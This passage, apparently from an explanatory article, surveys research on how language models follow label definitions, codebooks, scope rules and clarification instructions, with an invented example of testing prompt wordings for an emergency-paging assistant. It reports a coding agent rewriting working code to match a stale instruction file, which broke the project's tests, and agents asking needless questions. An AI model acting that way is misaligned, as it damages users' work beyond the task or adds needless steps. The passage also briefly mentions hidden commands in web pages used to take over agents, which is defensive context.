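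The researchers also gave the models definitions from other collections, including some that were much too narrow or too broad. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a particular group, made the models flag too few messages, by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. So the models did use the definitions, at least to adjust how readily they called something toxic.

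The models' confidence did not indicate that a definition was wrong for the collection. It averaged 88.1 with the right definition and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the six wrong ones, and was highest with a narrow definition of hate speech. As in Wu and Xiao's tests of missing definitions, a model could have high confidence in an answer based on the wrong meaning.

One of the wrong definitions gave slightly better results than the right one (82.6 per cent against 82.0). It may have been closer to the models' own concept, or to how the original annotators actually labelled the messages.

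Casanova and colleagues suggest checking a model's own concept before relying on it. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the answer was to a collection's definition. Models with more similar answers tended to be more accurate on that collection, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. The correlation is modest and doesn't show that the similarity caused the accuracy. But the check needs no labelled data, so the hosting company could ask several models what an emergency is before choosing one.

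### What a lower score shows

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested every possible arrangement of definitions and labels on four datasets. Their four models generally did worse when definitions were paired with the wrong labels. They take this as evidence that models rely on the definitions they receive, which seems at first to contradict the label-swapping audit. However, they also conclude that models often fall back on what they learned in training.

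In one dataset, a model judges whether, if one sentence is true, another must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction), or might be true (neutral). GPT-4 scored 0.83 when the definitions were matched to the right labels and an average of 0.74 when they were matched to the wrong ones. These scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

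If these scores compare the answers with the original labels, as the paper's description of the measure suggests, it is possible to work out what a model that followed every definition would have scored. Three definitions have five wrong arrangements. In three of these, two definitions trade places and one stays put, so the model would match a third of the original labels, which is chance level and scores 0. In the other two arrangements, all three definitions move and the model would match none of the labels, which scores −0.5 when the labels are equally common. The average is:

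> (3 × 0 + 2 × −0.5) / 5 = −0.2

GPT-4 averaged 0.74, which is much closer to its normal score than to −0.2. So it mostly kept the original labels, although the swapped definitions changed some of its answers.

The studies are compatible because a definition can influence a model's answers without controlling them. A model told that a march is a crowd standing still may pick a third category, which lowers its accuracy just as following the definition would. A fall in accuracy after a swap therefore shows only that the definition had some influence. To tell whether the model followed it, researchers have to count the answers that match the new definition, as Mishra and colleagues did.

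A definition's influence on a model also seems to depend on how well developed the model's own concept is. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, expert definitions lowered GPT-4's score from 0.86 to 0.80 on classifying the logical relations between sentences, but raised its score from 0.41 to 0.46 on sorting posts about mental health. GPT-4 probably already had a good concept of contradiction, but a weaker idea of what the mental health dataset meant by "spiritual and emotional" well-being.

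GPT-4 was also the only model in the study that declined to answer when the researchers replaced the logical definitions with plainly false ones, such as defining a contradiction as a sentence that must be true. Such a refusal is more useful than a confident label to someone with a faulty codebook.

### Swapping a name and narrowing a word

These tests mostly use small or older models. The full label-swapping audits used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the other studies, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024 or earlier. None of the four studies that changed or swapped definitions included a 2026 frontier model, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to one.

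A frontier model might do much better, since GPT-6 Astra followed simple redefinitions almost every time in Wu and Xiao's tests. But a codebook may have dozens of related definitions that the model has to apply to long documents.

Swapping labels is also a harsher change than a sensible author would make. The model has to call a march a rally, and a human coder given such a codebook would probably assume it contained a mistake. By contrast, a company that narrows "emergency" to faults on its own side keeps most of the word's ordinary meaning. Mishra and colleagues present the swap as a stress test and acknowledge that it doesn't test whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category.

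The toxicity study comes closer to testing that, and its models did respond to narrower definitions. Mohammadi and colleagues' study is less encouraging. It gave GPT-4 slightly wrong definitions, including one that described entailment as a sentence that is possibly true, when it should be necessarily true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the wrong and the correct definitions, which suggests that the errors had little effect on its answers.

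Halterman and Keith tested exceptions in *Codebook LLMs*. They added a note to a category saying it did not apply if a document discussed an elephant, and they added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. The model should drop the category only when both additions are present, so they tested all four combinations, with and without each addition, and required a correct answer in each. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly.

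They also found that Mistral-7B violated an exception already in a codebook. The category for support of welfare explicitly excluded education, but the model chose it for a sentence about increasing education funding. The model offered "EDUCATION_POSITIVE" as an alternative, so it had evidently identified the sentence's topic.

A developer can run a less extreme version of these tests on a current model. The hosting company, for example, could collect messages that describe emergencies in the ordinary sense but not under its own definition, such as reports of shops that went down because of their owners' mistakes. If the model labels most of these as emergencies, it isn't applying the definition, even if it labels the other messages correctly.

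### When the codebook leaves something out

A model can also give wrong answers because the codebook is incomplete. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared the definitions of protest in four codebooks that researchers use to classify events.

| Event | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protests alone | Excluded, needs "a large number" | Excluded, needs at least three | Included implicitly | Included |
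| Protesters use violence | Included | Excluded | Included as a type of protest | Included |
| People protest online | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |
| Workers go on strike | Included | Excluded unless they also demonstrate | Included as a type of protest | Not recorded |
| A crowd supports a policy | Not mentioned | Excluded | Recorded as diplomatic cooperation | Recorded as a rally |

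The codebooks serve different purposes, so none of these definitions is the correct one. A researcher who gives a model only the word "protest" leaves the choice of definition to the model. Human annotators would soon ask whether strikes count or how many people must take part, which would force the researcher to decide. A language model usually returns a plausible label without asking, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure".

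They used a simulation to show how much harm a missing exclusion can do. In the simulated country, a peaceful protest raises the outcome being studied by 1 unit, and a violent event lowers it by 5. One codebook excludes violent events from "protest". The other doesn't mention violence, so annotators who use it count both peaceful and violent events.

From the probabilities in the simulation, about 74 per cent of the events that the incomplete codebook counts as protests are peaceful and 26 per cent are violent. The estimated effect of a protest is then roughly:

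> 0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5) = −0.54

The true effect is +1, so the researcher would get the direction of the protests' effect wrong. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the error remains even if the model applies the incomplete codebook perfectly. Statistical methods that correct a model's labels against human ones wouldn't help either, because the human annotators used the same codebook.

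Halterman and Keith suggest a practical test of whether a codebook is complete. Two experts who work separately, using only the codebook, should agree almost every time. A codebook for statements by European politicians shows why they have to work separately. Tai and Li (2026) note in *When F1 Is Not Enough* that its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many doubtful cases in conversation without writing the answers down.

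### Finding and repairing a faulty definition

Tai and Li developed a procedure for deciding whether a model's errors come from the codebook. They look for categories with unusually poor results, check which categories the model confuses them with, and read five to ten of the affected documents. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made the mistake. If it supports the model's answer, or if people labelled similar documents differently, the problem is in the human labels. Tai and Li revise the codebook only when the same unclear or conflicting wording explains most of the cases they read and they can fix it without inventing a new rule.

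Llama-3.3-70B labelled events using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. It correctly recognised only 42 per cent of the events in the category "Other" and labelled another 30 per cent as assassinations. The codebook's definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the category to any case where a body was found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Many unexplained killings fitted the clarification but not the definition.

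Tai and Li added a requirement that the report indicate that someone had singled out the victim, and they clarified when "Other" applies. On new documents, the F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The F1 for riots rose from 0.73 to 0.77, even though the definition of riots was unchanged, because the model put fewer of them under "Other". The average across all twelve categories hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

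They did not reword the definition of another weak category, government attacks on civilians. The model often missed these attacks, but the human labelers had been inconsistent, putting near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses in different categories. Rewording the definition to fit those labels might have raised the score without making the category clearer.

The codebook for European politicians contradicted itself. It classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, but elsewhere allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. Tai and Li specified that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. Average F1 on new documents rose from 0.65 to 0.68, with the clearest gain in statements that share credit with others.

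The higher scores mean that Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the human labels more often after the changes, but they don't prove that the new definitions are better. Tai and Li acknowledge that independent human coders would provide a stronger test.

A repair that helped one model also didn't always help another. The changes to the violence codebook helped Gemma-4-31B too. But rewriting the credit-sharing category based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044, while lowering Llama's by 0.029 and Llama's average across the four categories by 0.035.

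## Ways of stating scope and what each costs

A definition is one way to repair a prompt such as the hosting company's, "Only answer questions about billing. In an emergency, page the on-call engineer." The company could also list the emergencies, add an exception, say which of two sources to follow, give a reason or some examples, or tell the assistant to ask someone. Each wording in the table settles something but fails on a case that could easily come up.

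| Form | Possible wording | What it settles | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "An emergency is a customer's site that has been unreachable for ten minutes." | The threshold | The site loads, but its checkout takes no payments |
| Closed list | "Page for a dead server, a security breach or a failed backup, and for nothing else." | Which events count | Water is leaking into the data centre |
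| Exception | "Answer only billing questions, unless someone may be in danger." | One conflict that the company foresaw | Any conflict that it didn't foresee |
| Precedence | "If a customer and the status page disagree about an outage, go by the status page." | Which source to follow | The status page is an hour out of date |
| Reason | "We page at night because an outage costs shops their sales." | Unlisted faults that cost sales | A fault costs no sales but exposes passwords |
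| Examples | "Page if a shop goes offline. Don't page over a forgotten password." | These cases and very similar ones | A shop is online but very slow |
| Asking first | "If you aren't sure whether to page, ask the night supervisor." | Who decides doubtful cases | The assistant is sure, and wrong |

### Definitions and closed lists

The company might instead define an emergency as "a serious problem that needs immediate attention". This barely helps, because the assistant still has to decide what counts as serious and whether "immediate" means within five minutes or before morning. A customer locked out of his account, for example, would say that his password needs immediate attention. A definition such as "unreachable for ten minutes" avoids the problem because software can check it.

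Models can apply a simple written rule reliably. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite policies that stated when an agent had to ask before acting. The models scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. In all six errors, a model asked a needless question after noticing a detail that the policy didn't make relevant, such as a legal hold on a file.

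Complicated rules are harder for models to apply. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested whether language models could decide which scenario in a clinical guideline fitted a patient. Adding the guideline's written entry rules to the prompt raised exact agreement with the reference answers from 38.3 to 59.5 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and other additions didn't consistently raise it further. A program that applied the rules directly reached 79.9 per cent. If the hosting company's definition depends only on facts that its monitoring software already records, the company may do better to let that software page the engineer and use the assistant for messages that somebody has to read.

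A closed list spares the assistant from judging how serious a problem is, but an assistant that reads it literally will ignore the leak in the data centre because it isn't listed. Writing "such as" before the list allows for other problems, but the assistant must then judge how serious they are. Closed lists suit permissions better than emergencies because a missing permission usually does less harm. If the company forgets to list a permitted action, the assistant stops and someone has to grant permission, which is usually only a nuisance, but if it forgets to list an emergency, nobody wakes the engineer. The "Scope of consent" block, which made coding agents less overeager in hand-picked scenarios, also stated what was permitted.

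### Exceptions

An exception can fix a conflict that the author has noticed. OpenAI fixed one by letting the CareFlow assistant skip the patient lookup in an emergency. If the author leaves an exception out, the model has to infer it, and models do this poorly.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models meet requirements that a prompt doesn't mention. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini then worked from prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time.

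The models did best on format, at 70.7 per cent. For instance, they often opened with a summary without being told to. They reached only 22.9 per cent on conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about the weather when it matters. Exceptions are also conditional requirements, so an author with room for only a few more sentences should probably use them to state exceptions rather than to ask for headings and summaries.

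### Which source to follow

With a rule of precedence, an author specifies which of two sources the model should follow when they conflict, without having to predict what the conflicts will be about. The best evidence for this form comes from coding projects with outdated instructions. Developers usually describe a project's conventions to coding agents in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, but often don't update the file when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8 per cent of such files after first saving them.

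Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. The instruction might be to print progress messages with "print", while the code used a logging system. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. Adding the feature required four or five choices between the two conventions.

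In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence that began "When a repository's documentation and its existing code disagree ...". The sentence also asked the agent to "point out each inconsistency you found between the documentation and the code" in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
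| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict but followed the outdated file anyway. Codex CLI sometimes went further and rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. With the sentence, the tests passed in every run.

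Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software presents the instruction file as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a stranger can't take over an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The added sentence is itself an instruction, so an agent that follows the code is now obeying the user.

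In every project in the experiment, the file was out of date and the code was right. But a team that decides to replace "print" with logging may well update the file first and the code over the following month. During that month, the same sentence would make agents keep writing "print". The experiment measured how many errors the sentence fixes, but had no such project in which to measure how many it would cause. The request to report inconsistencies is a useful safeguard because it gives the team a chance to notice the conflict between the file and the code.

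### Giving the reason

Giving the reason for a rule can lead a model to apply it more narrowly as well as more broadly. In Anthropic's example, ellipses are banned because software will read the replies aloud. If the same app later displays its replies on a screen, a model might decide that ellipses are acceptable there, and the author may disagree.

No controlled test seems to have measured how much a reason adds to an otherwise unchanged prompt. DiSorbo and colleagues found that explanations helped GPT-4o make sensible exceptions, but they used the explanations for training. A direct test would need cases covered by both the rule's wording and its reason, cases covered only by the wording, and cases covered only by the reason. If the model uses the reason, adding it should change the answers in the second and third groups but not in the first.

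People can also argue with a reason. Suppose the company explains that it limits the assistant to billing because customers have acted on wrong technical advice. A customer may reply that he has run servers for twenty years and can tell good advice from bad. He may be right, but the assistant can't check. A ban without a reason would have given him less to argue with. The company could add that the limit applies to every customer, however experienced.

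### Choosing examples

Anthropic recommends examples that resemble real use, cover edge cases and vary enough that Claude doesn't learn an unintended pattern. If every example of an emergency involves an online shop, the assistant may conclude that an outage on a doctor's booking site doesn't count. Two examples are more informative when they differ in a single fact. "A shop is offline because our server failed: page" and "A shop is offline because its owner deleted the files: don't page" show that the cause matters. An outage and a forgotten password could differ in many relevant ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

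Examples also need revising whenever the definition changes, as the tests with Mistral-7B's codebook showed.

### When to ask first

An instruction to ask the user also needs a stated scope, because an agent that asks about everything is useless. Anthropic suggests requiring Claude Opus 4.6 to get confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, could be destructive or affect shared systems. Its examples include deleting a branch and commenting on a colleague's work. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6.2 limits questions to a "significant change in task scope", a real obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, and irreversible or destructive actions. "Significant" and "hard to reverse" also depend on context, so Anthropic's examples help clarify which actions are meant.

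Without such an order, models differ in what makes them hesitate. Pochampally gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and had them choose between acting, asking permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. Every model's willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user hadn't requested the action. Making the action irreversible lowered willingness by 17 to 63 points, but making its result visible to other people had almost no effect. An author who wants a check before anything goes out to customers should therefore say so in the instructions.

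Pochampally then gave the models tools and had them carry out 48 of the same tasks themselves. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements, but it asked the user a question in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways; for example, the acting model had to devise the action itself. A developer still can't learn how often an agent will check with its user by asking the agent whether it would.

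The form of a model's question also affects whether it acts on the reply. Pochampally answered models' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then acted in 97.5 per cent of cases when they had simply asked for permission, 65 per cent when they had offered an alternative, and 33 per cent when they had asked about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or tonight?" An instruction telling a model to ask should call for one question that a busy supervisor can answer in a word.

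### What questions can recover

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, estimated how much agents would gain if someone answered their questions. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made versions in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version in four agent frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions. Instead, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked something with the same system's average result on the complete instructions:

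> Estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F, averaged over all runs

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate with complete instructions. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and respects every restriction.

| Missing from the instruction | Completed the task | Respected the restrictions | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
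|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent seldom asks about a missing restriction because it can finish the job as often without it, though it breaks a rule it never saw. A missing goal is easier to detect because the agent can't tell what to produce. The 4.7 per cent shows that telling an agent to ask questions can't replace stating what is off limits. It isn't evidence of disobedience, since the agents couldn't obey rules left out of their instructions, and the researchers had provided tools that broke those rules. The estimates are also generous, because they assume that every answer would supply all the missing information.

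Many of the questions that AI systems ask are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 per cent) asked for clarification more than 5 per cent of the time. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated. Within the same task, four models did better in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they did not, and five did worse.

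A reasonable question can make things worse. In one failure, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. The hosting company's assistant runs the same risk if it asks a customer whether his outage counts as an emergency, since he will almost certainly say yes. It should ask him for facts, such as when the site went down, and ask the supervisor what the instruction covers.

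Making an agent ask more questions doesn't ensure that it asks useful ones. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), six of eight models rarely asked about rules that would matter in later tasks. Forcing the models to ask raised the number of questions to about one per session for seven of the eight, but choosing what to ask remained the main difficulty. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), clarifying a missing goal helped most about a tenth of the way through a task, but GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through on average. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 per cent of sessions and succeeded in 3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent and succeeded in 11 per cent. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking questions is harmful.

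### Several forms in one instruction

Most careful instructions mix these forms. For example, Anthropic supplies a block of text for any product whose users might ask about doses of medicine. It applies only when "the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child", with an exception for healthcare professionals who ask as part of their work. Under its rules, a doctor's prescription takes precedence over the dose on the packet, and Claude asks for the child's age and weight if the parent gives neither. The block also includes a reason, that even a small error can harm an infant.

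The word "explicitly" makes the condition easier to apply, but a literal reader could decide that the block doesn't apply if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give for a weight of 11 kilograms without mentioning a child, even though no adult weighs that little. Anthropic provides different versions for different models and tells developers to copy them exactly, so it evidently thinks the details matter, but it gives no figures for any version. The first version uses about 200 words to cover one kind of question.

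### What longer prompts cost

Each added sentence may help with the case it covers but make the model slightly worse at following the other instructions. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement at a time, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. When they stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama. At 85 per cent, a reply misses about three of the 19 on average.

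Both models are from 2024, but newer ones also have limits. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed preprint, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as how many paragraphs to write and which words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8 per cent of its essays with 10 rules, 75.0 per cent with 20, 23.8 per cent with 40 and none with 80. The other four models also fell to zero or nearly zero by 80 rules. Changing the prompt's layout from plain text to headings, prose or a table did not reliably improve the results.

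Some of the fall is expected, because a perfect essay must follow every rule and more rules give more chances to break one. If Claude Sonnet 5 broke each rule as rarely among 40 as among 10, and independently of the others, it would write a perfect essay with probability 0.938⁴, or about 77 per cent. It did so only 24 per cent of the time, so it must also have become worse at following individual rules.

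Those rules all applied to every essay, but most sentences about scope matter only occasionally. The rule for data-centre floods, for example, doesn't apply to a message about a late invoice. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) found that how often rules apply affects how many a model can follow, at least for GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. Kutomanov gave it rules for replacing particular words in a meaningless text. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95 per cent of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. A system prompt with 40 rarely used exceptions may therefore work better than Eliav's figures suggest.

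In long conversations, many agents summarise earlier messages to save space, and the summary may leave out a limit that the user stated. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that explicitly telling two open models to preserve such limits helped, but their summaries still kept fewer than 40 per cent of them. A separate step that extracted the limits kept 90.3 per cent.

A prompt writer can save space by cutting requirements that the model meets anyway. Yang and colleagues used a search program to find the best subset of requirements to state, which made prompts more than 40 per cent shorter and raised Llama's average accuracy by 3.8 per cent. But the model's default behaviour may change in the next version. One update made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements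 as for stated ones, so a prompt writer who cuts a requirement should keep testing whether the model meets it.

### Testing a new wording

The hosting company can compare two wordings on a set of test messages. The set should include clear emergencies, borderline cases, and messages that look like emergencies but aren't what the company means by the word, such as an angry message headed "EMERGENCY" about an invoice. Someone at the company should decide the right action for each message before seeing any results, because a confident answer is tempting to agree with. If two colleagues can't agree about a message, the company needs to settle its policy before it edits the prompt.

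The test should record whether the assistant pages the engineer, because asking it questions about the instruction is a poor substitute. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the right rule in 97.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions before starting its computer tasks. But each task had three versions of its rule, and the model completed only 37.8 per cent of tasks under all three.

The company should test each wording several times on every message, since answers vary between runs. It should also compare repeated runs of the old wording with each other. If four messages change from right to wrong or back when the prompt stays the same, four changes under a new wording are only weak evidence that the wording made a difference.

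Suppose the new wording defines an emergency as a fault that stops a customer's site from working, and adds "If in doubt, page, because a missed outage is worse than a needless call." The company runs each wording five times on each of 100 messages, and counts a wording as right on a message if at least four of the five runs are right. The messages and results here are invented.

| Type of message | Messages | Right with old wording | Errors repaired | New errors | Right with new wording |
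|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear emergency | 30 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 29 |
| Borderline | 40 | 18 | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Excluded | 30 | 29 | 0 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 20 | 9 | 83 |

Accuracy rises from 72 to 83 per cent. The new wording corrects 20 of the 28 old errors, a rescue rate of 71 per cent, but it also introduces errors in 9 of the 72 previously right answers, a corruption rate of 12.5 per cent. Six of those nine new errors are needless pages.

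Whether the new wording is better depends on how often each type of message arrives. Suppose a normal month brings 5 clear emergencies, 20 borderline messages and 300 like the excluded ones. At the rates in the table, the old wording would make about 22 errors a month and the new one about 75. The new wording would cause 60 extra false alarms among the excluded messages, which would cost $18,000 at the earlier figure of $300 each. It would make about seven fewer errors on the other messages, but even if every error avoided were a missed outage costing $900, the saving would be only $6,450.

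Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. Twenty-nine messages changed, with 20 repairs and 9 new errors. If repairs and new errors were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time. Among the excluded messages, all six changes were for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence that the new wording wakes the engineer too often is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence that it helps overall.

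Instructions that make a model more alert to something often lead it to bring that thing up where it does not apply. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models consider an unstated condition on which the right answer depended. The prompts raised the share of answers that mentioned the condition from 30–50 per cent to 84–96 per cent, but the models also mentioned it when it no longer applied. The prompts corrected few errors and introduced many new ones, which a test containing only cases where the condition applied would have missed.

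The company might now keep the definition, which probably fixed many of the borderline cases, and remove "If in doubt, page". It should test that change on newly written messages, because it has already used these 100 to choose the wording.
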